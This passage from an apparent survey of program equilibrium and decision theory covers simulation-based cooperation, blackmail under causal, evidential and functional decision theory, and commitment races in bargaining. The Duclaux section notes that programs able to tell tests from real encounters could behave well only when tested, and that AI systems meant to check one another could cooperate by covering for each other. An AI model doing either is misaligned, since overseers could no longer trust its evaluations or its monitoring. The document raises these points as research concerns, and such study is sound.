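In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld solves this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright, and every program further up the chain copies that cooperation. Both players therefore get 3. With ε at 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average.

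Suppose one player instead submits a program that always defects. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.1 and defects with probability 0.9, so the defector gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. It would have got 3 by submitting Oesterheld's program too. The other player gets 0.9, which is 0.1 less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself.

An opponent might cooperate only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability *p*, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9*p*, and the opponent's expected payoff is 1.4 + 2.5*p* − 0.9*p*². This rises with *p* and reaches 3 at *p* = 1, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. An opponent that cooperates one time in three, hoping for the split of 4.33 to 1, gets only about 2.13, and its intended victim gets 1.8. So a player who submits this program makes the lopsided deal unprofitable, much as a target does by binding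 itself to refuse. With these payoffs, however, the player must keep ε from exceeding one third, because above that an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally.

The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Oesterheld proved that one can turn other strategies of this type into programs in the same way, and that the programs inherit the strategies' properties, such as how far an opponent can exploit them. A program that relies on proofs can also cooperate with one that relies on simulation. For example, one proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will". It can prove this about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies it, so both cooperate.

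Like FairBot, the program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, thought this was rather sad, since many programs in real tournaments are simply naive and one would like to exploit them. Oesterheld was less sure, because a strategic player might randomise among several programs: one that always cooperates, one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program facing the unconditional cooperator can't tell whether the encounter is real or another program on the list is testing it. How much to exploit apparent naivety therefore depends on who probably wrote the other program.

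With three or more players, each program simulates at least two others, and each of those simulates at least two more. The simulations multiply faster than their small chance of stopping can end them. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every simulation the same list of random numbers, so they all stop at the same point. The programs can support more outcomes if the players share a source of randomness than if they have only private randomness. In some cases with only private randomness, nobody has worked out which outcomes the programs can support.

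### Paying to simulate

In a program game, each player reads the other's program without giving up any payoff. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a more limited case in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), where one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it is about to do. They prove that simulation can make both players better off when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player being simulated. But they also find games in which simulation makes both worse off.

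Simulation can help both sides, as in the example of a loan. If the lender makes no loan, both get 0. If it lends and the borrower repays, both get 2. If the borrower keeps the money, the lender gets −3 and the borrower 3. Without simulation, the borrower would keep the money, so the lender makes no loan. Suppose the lender can pay 0.3 to simulate the borrower and learn in advance whether it will repay. In one equilibrium, the borrower repays 90 per cent of the time, and the lender checks one time in three and otherwise lends without checking. The lender then averages 1.5 and the borrower 2. The borrower still cheats occasionally in this equilibrium, because if it always repaid, the lender would stop checking and the borrower would gain by keeping the money. There is also still an equilibrium in which the lender makes no loan.

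Simulation hurts both players when their cooperation depends on keeping something private. Suppose two firms would each gain 2 from a joint venture, but the venture includes a contest in which the first firm guesses which of two options the second has chosen. The winner takes 3 from the loser. Without simulation, the first firm guesses right half the time and both firms average 2. If the first firm can pay 0.3 to simulate the second and learn its choice, it will be tempted to do so, which would leave the second with −1. In equilibrium the second firm joins only 10 per cent of the time, and the averages fall to 0.2 for the first firm and 0 for the second. Both would gain if the first firm could show that it was unable to simulate the second.

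The ability to simulate can also introduce threats into a game that had none. Suppose that in the threat game, the threatener privately decides whether to pay 0.5 to bind itself. If the target can't check, paying gains the threatener nothing, so it doesn't bind itself, the target refuses, and both get 0.

Now let the target check whether the threatener is bound, where checking lowers its payoff by 0.5. The peaceful outcome is still an equilibrium, but there are new ones. In one, the threatener binds itself 90 per cent of the time. The target checks 10 per cent of the time and gives in if the threat is real. The other 90 per cent of the time, it gives in without checking. The threatener gets 4.5 and the target gets −5, which leaves the two worse off in total. Binding is worthwhile for the threatener because the target sometimes checks. A target that can verify threats is therefore easier to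 threaten than one known to be unable to.

### Private information

Two players who can read each other's programs may still not know everything that matters. For example, each may know how the other will respond to an attack but not how strong the other's army is.

Suppose two claimants dispute a prize worth 10, and a fight costs each of them 2. The first claimant knows whether it is strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. The second thinks the two equally likely and makes a single offer. A strong claimant expects 6 from fighting, so an offer of 6 would always prevent a fight and leave the second claimant with 4. An offer just above 0 leaves the second claimant with about 5 on average, because a weak opponent accepts it, leaving nearly 10, and a strong one fights, leaving an expected 0. The second claimant therefore makes the low offer, and half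 the time the two fight and waste 4 in total.

A strong claimant that could prove its strength might avoid the fight, and a settlement of 7 to 3 would be better for both sides. But showing its defences can also reveal where they are thin. If that cuts its chance of winning to 50 per cent, fighting is worth only 3 to it, and the second claimant need offer only 3. A strong claimant that foresees this does not reveal its defences, and fights instead.

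Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton propose a remedy in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Their players can commit to revealing private information only if the other player has made a suitable commitment. In the example, the strong claimant's program would reveal its defences only to a program bound to offer 7 on seeing them. They prove a folk theorem for this setting, with conditions under which the players can reach outcomes that are efficient even given both players' private information. They also show how to build such commitments from programs that simulate one another, which gives an approximate equilibrium.

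The remedy works only if players can prove their information, because a weak claimant would otherwise claim to be strong. The result is another folk theorem, so it allows many divisions of the gain. A strong claimant might get 7, or only slightly more than the 6 it expected from a fight.

### Seeing only part of a program

Full access to another agent's code is rare. Someone may be able to question an AI model without seeing its inner workings, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for what the other program might be, instead of the other program's code. Their adapted FairBot adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold, which is set higher for more caution.

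Unlike the original FairBot, the adapted version can be exploited. Its proofs are still correct, but they may be about programs that the other player didn't submit, so a defector that looks enough like a cooperator can get 5 while the adapted FairBot gets 0.

The extreme case is a player who can change what its program does without changing anything the other side observes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, program equilibria in which nobody randomises can only produce outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing doesn't help if a program can tell tests from real encounters, because it can then behave well in the tests and differently elsewhere. A commitment to refuse threats has the same weakness if the target could swap in a program that gives in but looks the same to the threatener.

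For cases between the extremes, they calculated the equilibria for a library of eight programs and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the available information removes. Full cooperation appeared quite suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and information about how programs behave, every equilibrium at 47 per cent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, 14 per cent transparency was enough, but programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency.

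The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumed answer to an open question about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues don't treat more cooperation as good in itself, because they are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Mutual cooperation between such systems would mean covering up for each other.

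*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces program text with a number that each player chooses. A player's chance of cooperating rises with the sum of its own number and γ times the other player's, and is one half when that sum is 0. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Each player learns by adjusting its own number in whatever direction raises its own payoff.

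Suppose both start near 0, so that each cooperates about half the time. If a player raises its own number slightly, it cooperates more, which costs it 1.5 per unit of extra cooperation. The other player also cooperates more, by γ times as much, and each unit of that is worth 3.5. Learning therefore moves towards cooperation when 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, or when γ is above 3/7, about 0.43. For payoffs *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*, from the lone defector's down to the lone cooperator's, the general threshold is

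γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*).

Passing the threshold doesn't make the players safe from exploitation. Suppose the numbers can range from −5 to 5 and γ is 0.5, just above the threshold. If both players are at 5, each gets almost exactly 3. But if one jumps to −5, it cooperates only about 8 per cent of the time, while the other still cooperates about 92 per cent of the time. The player that jumped then gets about 4.55, and the other gets 0.31. A player making only small adjustments near the starting point would never find this option. With γ at 1.5, the player that jumped would get 0.31.

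Todorov and colleagues therefore give a separate test for whether cooperation is stable. They hold one player at full cooperation and check that the other's payoff never falls as its own number rises. They also let small neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that began with a coupling above the threshold went on to cooperate, but those that began with no coupling did not reliably find it. All of this assumes that each player can see all of the other's numbers and that the two are in identical positions.

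## Thought experiments on giving in to threats

Unlike players in a program game, who fix their responses before anyone acts, an agent that receives a threat has often fixed nothing beforehand. In the threat game, if the threatener is already bound to carry out its threat and the target is still free to choose, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing. Giving in seems the better choice, but an agent known to reason this way invites threats. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a rational agent can refuse anyway, without a contract, machine or other outside device to hold it to its word.

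The evidence in this section consists of imagined cases, which stipulate the stakes and how well one agent can predict another. These cases can show what follows from a rule for making choices, but not how often such situations arise.

### Intending what one would not want to do

The older debate was about nuclear weapons. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. The nation also knows that if the attack came, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the leaders responsible but also kill many millions of innocent civilians.

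The nation is defending itself, but in the terms used here it is a threatener. Like a target that wants a reputation for refusing, it would benefit from being disposed to do something that it would have good reason not to do when the time came.

Kavka first argued that it can be right to form an intention even when carrying it out would be wrong. We usually judge an intention by the intended act, since intentions normally matter only through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also affects what the other side does, and if it works, the act never happens. His argument assumes that when a vast amount of unjust harm is at stake, one should do whatever is expected to turn out best, as long as this carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

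He then argued that a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention. An agent can rationally intend to do something only if it sees adequate reasons for doing it, and this agent sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. It can vow to retaliate, but then it is only trying to form the intention.

The agent may therefore have to corrupt itself. Strategists had already suggested handing control of a threatened punishment to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine. Kavka's agent also needs a device of this kind, and Kavka added a third candidate, the agent's own future self. The agent could, for example, undergo re-education in the hope of coming to care more about retribution than about innocent lives. If this failed, it could still bluff.

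The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, as Darwall explains, considered the theory that one should always maximise one's own utility to be self-defeating, because people who accept it often do worse by its own standard than people who accept a theory that requires them to keep mutually beneficial agreements. Others will often make such agreements only with people they expect to keep them. Gauthier's next step, as MacIntosh summarises it in *Two Gauthiers?*, is that if it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, it is also rational to act on that disposition afterwards.

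Gauthier applied this reasoning to deterrence in 1984. Suppose a nation would lose 100 if attacked and another 20 if it retaliated. If the chance of attack is 50 per cent without a policy of retaliation and 10 per cent with one, the policy reduces the expected loss from 50 to 12. Gauthier argued that retaliating would then be rational if an attack came, even though it would raise the nation's loss from 100 to 120.

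Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed with Gauthier that if a threat is justified, carrying it out needs no separate justification. He named Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis as holding that whether a threat is justified and whether carrying it out is justified are independent questions. Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devils Bargains*, although he thought most of Gauthier's paper was right. Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed retaliation, but Gauthier had wanted to do without such a commitment.

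Derek Parfit gave a different answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, but denied that this makes the later acts rational. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Parfit held that the man is rational to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally while it lasts.

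Parfit and Gauthier could agree about which disposition the man should have and still disagree about what he needs to do to get it. Someone convinced by Parfit would need the drug, because he would otherwise see at the crucial moment that refusing was a mistake, whereas someone convinced by Gauthier could refuse without it.

*Assure and Threaten* (1994) departs from parts of Gauthier's earlier argument. According to a later paper by MacIntosh, the revised theory was meant to justify keeping assurances but no longer carrying out threats. A natural reason to separate the two is that an agent who keeps an assurance can be better off than if it had never given one. For example, a borrower who repays a loan as promised can still benefit from having had the money, which nobody would have lent him without the promise. But a threatener that carries out its threat in the threat game gets −2, and it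 would have had 0 if it had never made the threat.

Like a threat, a disposition to refuse leaves the agent that has it worse off if it fails to deter. The target then gets −10, whereas without the disposition it would have given in and got −5. An argument that justifies keeping promises therefore doesn't automatically justify refusing threats.

MacIntosh thinks that neither version of Gauthier's theory makes it rational to keep assurances or carry out threats. In his view, that would require the agent to revise its aims. A prisoner who has promised to cooperate, for example, would have to care more about keeping promises than about minimising his time in jail.

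### Three decision theories and a blackmailer

Later writers asked the same question about general rules for making choices. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best expected effects. It treats everything its action can't influence, including the past, as fixed.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the action it would most like to learn it had taken. It judges each action by what the world is probably like if it takes that action, whether or not the action is the cause.

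*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a more recent theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everything that depends on the procedure, including the expectations of anyone who predicts the agent by working through the same reasoning.

The standard test is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and has already left. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what they contain and the transparent one adds $1,000 either way. Evidential and functional reasoners take only the opaque box. Agents who take one box average $990,000, and those who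 take both average $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the three theories to a blackmail case. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the target within 24 hours can stop it. She can predict the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the target to pay. What should a target do on receiving her blackmail letter?

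Causal and evidential reasoners both pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she starts the program. Both kinds of reasoner would have paid in advance for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

A functional reasoner refuses to pay even without a binding commitment. If its procedure leads it to pay, the blackmailer expects payment and the reasoner loses $1,000, but if its procedure leads it to refuse, she expects refusal and leaves it alone. It prefers to be left alone, so it refuses. An updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information, would refuse for much the same reason.

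If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent that refuses never receives the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who mistakenly expects payment from a refuser 0.09 per cent of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, so the functional reasoner refuses even after receiving the letter. If the error rate were 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the reasoner would pay. The break-even rate is one in a thousand, the ratio of the $1,000 demand to the $1,000,000 harm.

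Functional decision theory thus lets an agent refuse without an outside device, but the refusal protects the agent only if threateners can predict it.

An evidential reasoner can also lose money where a causal reasoner would not. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if either the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the rumour is true and she will not pay. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying after she gets the letter is evidence that there are no termites. But the payment has no effect on whether the house has termites. If the rumour has an even chance of being true, she pays $500 on average for nothing.

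*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) contains an earlier version, in which the victim is an AI system that trades shares. The sender makes no threat in either version, since he doesn't announce that he will harm anyone. He exploits the way the victim treats her own choice as evidence.

### Is it too late to refuse?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who is certain never to be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks this person should obviously pay. People who refuse to pay may be less likely to be blackmailed, but it is too late for this person to avoid blackmail.

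Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that functional reasoners end up better off, and Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. For example, at an error rate of 0.09 per cent, 90 out of 100,000 agents who refuse receive the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $90 million in total. Another 100,000 agents who pay lose $1,000 each, or $100 million in total. The refusers do better as a group, but each of the 90 would have done better by paying.

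Schwarz allows that an engineer designing an agent might care about its results over its whole life. But even then the best design depends on the environment, since someone could punish agents for using functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard such cases as unfair. They limit their claim to problems where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, not on how it reaches its decision. They admit they have no precise definition of a fair problem.

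Schwarz also describes a case in which functional decision theory seems to lead an agent to choose badly. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and also followed functional decision theory. If the theory led people in this position not to have children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. He therefore has children, although his choice can't affect whether he was born.

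This case shows that a functional reasoner considers more than the consequences of its own disposition. It has to work out what else would be different if its procedure gave another output, which can mean imagining that a mathematical function has a value it doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares give no general method for this and list it as an open problem.

Schwarz prefers to change what the agent wants. An agent with enough pride would rather ruin the blackmailer than submit, so it refuses even under causal decision theory. In the threat game, a target that values defiance at 6 gets −4 by refusing and −5 by giving in. A threatener that can see this makes no threat. Schwarz's proposal is close to MacIntosh's revision of aims and Kavka's self-corruption, although pride need not be a vice.

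### Selling boxes to a causal reasoner

A causal reasoner that pays a blackmailer at least avoids a greater loss. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which such a reasoner loses money it could have kept by declining to take part.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer can't use randomness to make the choice harder for her to predict.

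The box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly, which happens 25 per cent of the time. On average, the buyer pays $1 for a box worth $0.75, and the seller gains $0.25. An evidential reasoner therefore buys nothing.

A causal reasoner treats the boxes' contents as fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would take the first or the second box, and *p*₀ its probability that she predicted it would take neither.

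- The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂.
- The second box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁.
- Since *p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is one half or more.

By this reasoning, one of the boxes is worth at least $1.50, and buying it has an expected gain of at least $0.50, so the causal reasoner buys it. After buying, it treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction and values the box at only $0.75.

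In a longer version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and sells the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer, a causal reasoner, can't bind itself to a plan for Tuesday, so it forecasts its own choice as an outsider would. It expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It has lost money for certain, although it could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

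A causal reasoner would benefit from being able to bind itself, but how much depends on when it could do so. Before Sunday, it would pay up to $0.25 to bind itself to buy nothing, since it expects to lose that much otherwise. If it could not bind itself until Monday, it would refuse to pay the $0.20, because it could commit to buying nothing for free. But the prediction would already be fixed, so it would reason as it does on Tuesday and bind itself to buy a box. It would avoid the certain loss, but its expected loss would still be $0.25.

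In Newcomb's problem, too, a causal reasoner would pay up to $979,000 before the prediction to bind itself to take one box, but nothing afterwards. A causal reasoner therefore needs an outside commitment device before the other side forms its expectations.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller can profit with any accuracy above one half if she adjusts the prize. This answers a possible objection from defenders of causal decision theory, that nobody could predict the buyer so well. If the seller is right 51 per cent of the time and the prize is $2.02, the causal reasoner expects to gain at least 1 cent by buying, but the seller gains about 1 cent on average. People are often that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic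 program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

A buyer who chose by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict would find money half the time and gain $0.50 on average. The seller could respond by emptying the boxes whenever she saw the buyer toss a coin.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. The case doesn't rule out every theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. For example, a buyer might consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Each box looks likely to be empty under at least one set, so the buyer buys neither, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

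The seller exploits the buyer without threatening anyone. Like a blackmailer choosing whom to approach, she profits because she can predict how the buyer reasons.

### Giving in some of the time

A target can deter threats even if it sometimes gives in, as long as it does so rarely enough to keep threats unprofitable. In the threat game, threats become unprofitable once the expected rate of refusal passes 5/7, so the target can give in with any probability below 2/7, about 29 per cent. A target that gives in 28 per cent of the time deters a threatener that knows this, just as one that always refuses would. If the target is threatened anyway, it loses 8.6 on average, compared with 10 if it always refuses.

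The saving is much larger when carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener badly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's case, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if she carries out the threat, so the target can pay up to about 99.9 per cent of the time without making blackmail profitable. If it pays 99.8 per cent of the time, then on average the blackmailer loses about $1,000, and a target that she threatens by mistake loses about $3,000 instead of $1,000,000. This greatly weakens Schwarz's objection in such cases. But if publication would cost the blackmailer only $10, the target would have to refuse about 99 per cent of the time.

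The same idea applies to bargaining. One player proposes how to divide 10, and the other accepts or rejects, in which case both get nothing. Suppose 5 each is fair. A responder who accepts any positive offer will get very small offers, while a responder who rejects everything below 5 gets nothing whenever someone offers 4. A proposer who offers 4 keeps 6 if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts with probability below 5/6, the proposer averages less than 5 and would do better to offer 5.

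| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder's average, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 5/8 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 5/9 | 0.56 |

The responder still accepts most unfair offers, so a modest disagreement about fairness wastes much less than outright refusal would.

The responder still needs commitment to follow the rule. When the random draw lands on rejection, she would rather take the 4, and a causal reasoner with no binding device would take it. The proposer also has to know the responder's odds of rejecting, which are hard to observe, as with any mixed commitment.

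### Threats, baselines and mistakes

The rule doesn't work against a warning. If the threatener gained 1 by doing the harm instead of losing 2, it would profit whether the target gave in or refused, so no amount of refusing would deter it. A state that jails someone for not paying taxes may be in this position. Jailing them costs money, but the state may gain more than that from other taxpayers who see the punishment and comply. Someone who refused to pay with some probability would likely just go to jail with about the same probability.

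Whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline, and the rule doesn't specify which baseline to use. In the threat game, the natural baseline is 0 each, the result if nobody makes a threat. The bargaining example relied on an unsupported assumption that 5 was fair.

Suppose the proposer did more of the work and sincerely believes that he deserves 6. He offers 4, and a responder who thinks 5 is fair rejects it slightly more than one time in six. On average they waste about 1.7 of the 10, although neither is trying to exploit the other. They could avoid this if the responder revised her idea of fairness when a proposer disagreed with it, but if she always did so, proposers would gain by pretending to have a different view.

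A self-serving baseline turns the rule into a means of exploitation. If the responder decides that her fair share is 7 and the proposer's is 3, she accepts an equal split with probability just under 3/5. If the proposer knows this, his best offer is 7. In effect, she has used the calculation meant to protect her to threaten to destroy the gains unless he gives her more than half. If the proposer also thinks that he deserves 7 and offers 3, she accepts with probability just under 3/7, and on average they lose more than half of the 10.

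The target also has to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Suppose the target gives in 28 per cent of the time because it believes the threatener would gain 5, but the true gain is 8. The threatener then gains an average of 8 × 0.28 − 2 × 0.72 = 0.8 per threat, so it keeps making threats, and the target loses an average of 8.6 each time. The target can allow for such errors by giving in less often, but then it loses more from any threat that is still made. If it knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, it can be sure of making the threat unprofitable only by always refusing.

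A threatener has a reason to encourage these mistakes. If it convinces the target that carrying out the threat would cost the threatener 20, when the real cost is 2, the target will think it safe to give in up to 80 per cent of the time. If the target gives in 79 per cent of the time, the threatener gains an average of about 3.5 from the threat. Exaggerating the cost normally makes a threat less believable, but it helps a threatener that has already bound itself.

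Finally, some threateners don't respond to incentives. A machine may carry on making threats after its builder has gone, or a person may be too angry or confused to care whether they gain from threats. Against such a threatener, the target loses 5 by giving in and 8.6 on average by following the rule, a difference of 3.6. The rule saves the target 5 for each threat it deters. A target that can't tell the two kinds of threatener apart therefore does better with the rule than by always giving in, unless it faces more than about 1.4 unresponsive threats for each threat it deters. For a target that always refuses, the limit is 1, because it loses an extra 5 on each unresponsive threat.

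A target that could recognise unresponsive threateners would do better to give in to them and apply its odds only to the others. But ordinary threateners would then gain by making themselves unresponsive before the target could influence them.

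## Models of agents that hurry to commit

If a threatener and its target each hurry to bind themselves before seeing what the other has done, both may succeed, and then neither can back down.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each can either dare, which here means locking the steering wheel in place, or stay flexible and swerve. Payoffs are listed as (first driver, second driver).

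| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | (−9, −9) | (5, 1) |
| First driver swerves | (1, 5) | (3, 3) |

If the second driver can see that the first has locked its wheel, it swerves and gets 1 instead of −9, while the first gets 5. If neither can see the other's wheel in time, the game has two Nash equilibria in which neither driver randomises, and in each, one driver dares and the other swerves. Both drivers would like to be the one that dares, but nothing in the game determines which of them will.

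There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver dares with probability *p*, then

- daring is worth −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p*, and
- swerving is worth *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*.

Daring and swerving have the same expected payoff when *p* is 1/6. If each driver dares with that probability, both dare in 1 case in 36, and each gets an average payoff of about 2.67, a little less than the 3 they would get if both always swerved.

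This equilibrium requires each driver to estimate correctly how likely the other is to swerve. A driver does better by daring whenever it thinks the other will swerve more than 5/6 of the time. If each is 90 per cent sure that the other will swerve, each expects 3.6 from daring and 2.8 from swerving, so both dare and get −9. Each made the best choice given what it believed, but both were wrong about the other and find out too late to change their choices.

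In equilibrium, drivers dare less often when a crash is worse. If each driver lost 97 in a collision instead of 9, each would dare only 1 time in 50, and they would collide once in 2,500 games. Each would average 2.96, which is more than they would average with the milder crash. But two drivers who were each 99 per cent sure that the other would swerve would still dare and collide, losing 97 each.

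### Incompatible demands

Economists have studied the same problem in bargaining, where binding oneself means making a demand that carries a penalty for withdrawing it. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) presented the first formal model. Two players divide a pie of 100, and each announces a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to more than 100, each player privately learns its own penalty for backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, both get nothing.

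Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, works through a simple version in which backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole pie. A player with the high cost never backs down. Each player independently has the high cost with probability *q*. Dutta proves that for any *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players make incompatible demands and fail to agree with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

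An example shows why the players can't simply settle on half each. Suppose *q* is 1/4 and both are expected to demand 50, but one demands 65. If the other can back down for free, it will, because accepting gives it about 41 on average and sticking gives it 37.5 at most. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left over. The player that demanded 65 then faces these outcomes:

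| Who can't back down | Probability | It gets |
|---|---|---|
| Only the player that demanded 65 | 3/16 | 65 |
| Only the other player | 3/16 | 50 |
| Neither | 9/16 | 57.5 |
| Both | 1/16 | 0 |

The agent averages about 54, more than 50, so it has a reason to raise its demand. When *q* is large, the risk that both agents will be stuck can outweigh this gain, and equilibria without disagreement typically exist too.

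In Crawford's model a player chooses whether to stick to a commitment. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, leave that to chance. Each negotiator can pay a small cost to attempt a commitment, which succeeds with a fixed probability *q*. They prove that if *q* is less than 1, repeatedly discarding strategies that are always worse than some alternative leaves only one outcome, in which both negotiators demand everything and end in conflict with probability *q*².

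To see why, suppose each negotiator can only try to claim all 100 or make no attempt, they split the pie equally if neither ends up bound, and *q* is 0.9.

- If the other side makes no attempt, trying is worth 95 before its cost, and not trying is worth 50.
- If the other side tries, its attempt fails 10 per cent of the time. A negotiator that didn't try gets 50 in those cases and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5. One that did try usually gets the whole 100 in those cases, and averages 9.5.

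Trying to commit is better whatever the other side does, provided it costs less than 4.5. So both sides try, 81 per cent of negotiations fail, and each side averages less than 9.5 instead of the 50 it could have had.

This conflict is no longer inevitable if attempts to commit never fail. A negotiator facing a commitment that is certain to hold gains nothing by making its own, so it avoids the cost of committing and lets the other side take everything. Ellingsen and Miettinen find two such lopsided outcomes and a third in which conflict is very likely. In the simplified game, with a cost of 1, each side in the third outcome tries to commit 98 per cent of the time, and negotiations fail about 96 per cent of the time. Only this outcome treats the two sides alike. In an earlier working paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only alternative to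 costly conflict was for one party to have much more authority than the other.

These results are theorems, but they depend heavily on how commitment works. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, a later paper that builds on the 2008 model, notes that that model's conflict result applies when negotiators can attempt commitments only before the talks start. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random and negotiators can make new ones. The two sides still start with incompatible offers, but they agree once one side's commitment has lapsed, so the loss is a delay. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the terms.

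Dutta's model produces much less disagreement because the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn both costs almost exactly after they make their demands. The model is meant to fit public disputes. In 2011 the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill, and nobody knew at first which way public opinion would swing. Hazare drew so much support that he had a lot to lose by retreating. The government had less to lose, everyone could see this from the rallies and polls, and the government backed down.

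In this version, a greedier demand leaves less for the other side, who then finds it harder to concede and is more likely to stay committed. Dutta proves that the players never end in disagreement if both face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high enough. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a later paper by Dutta, also makes the strength of a commitment depend on what the players demand. In that model, bargainers who know each other well agree at once, though other equilibria involve delay.

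Not everyone gains by committing early. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) analyse a game in which a proposer and a responder can both bind themselves before the proposer suggests how to divide 12 euros. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 and the responder gets nothing. Suppose the responder has bound herself to accept no less than 8. A proposer who waited can offer 8 and keep 4, but one who had bound himself to keep at least 6 gets only 2, because no division satisfies both commitments. The proposer never does worse by waiting, because he sees the responder's commitment before he makes his proposal.

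### Commitment races

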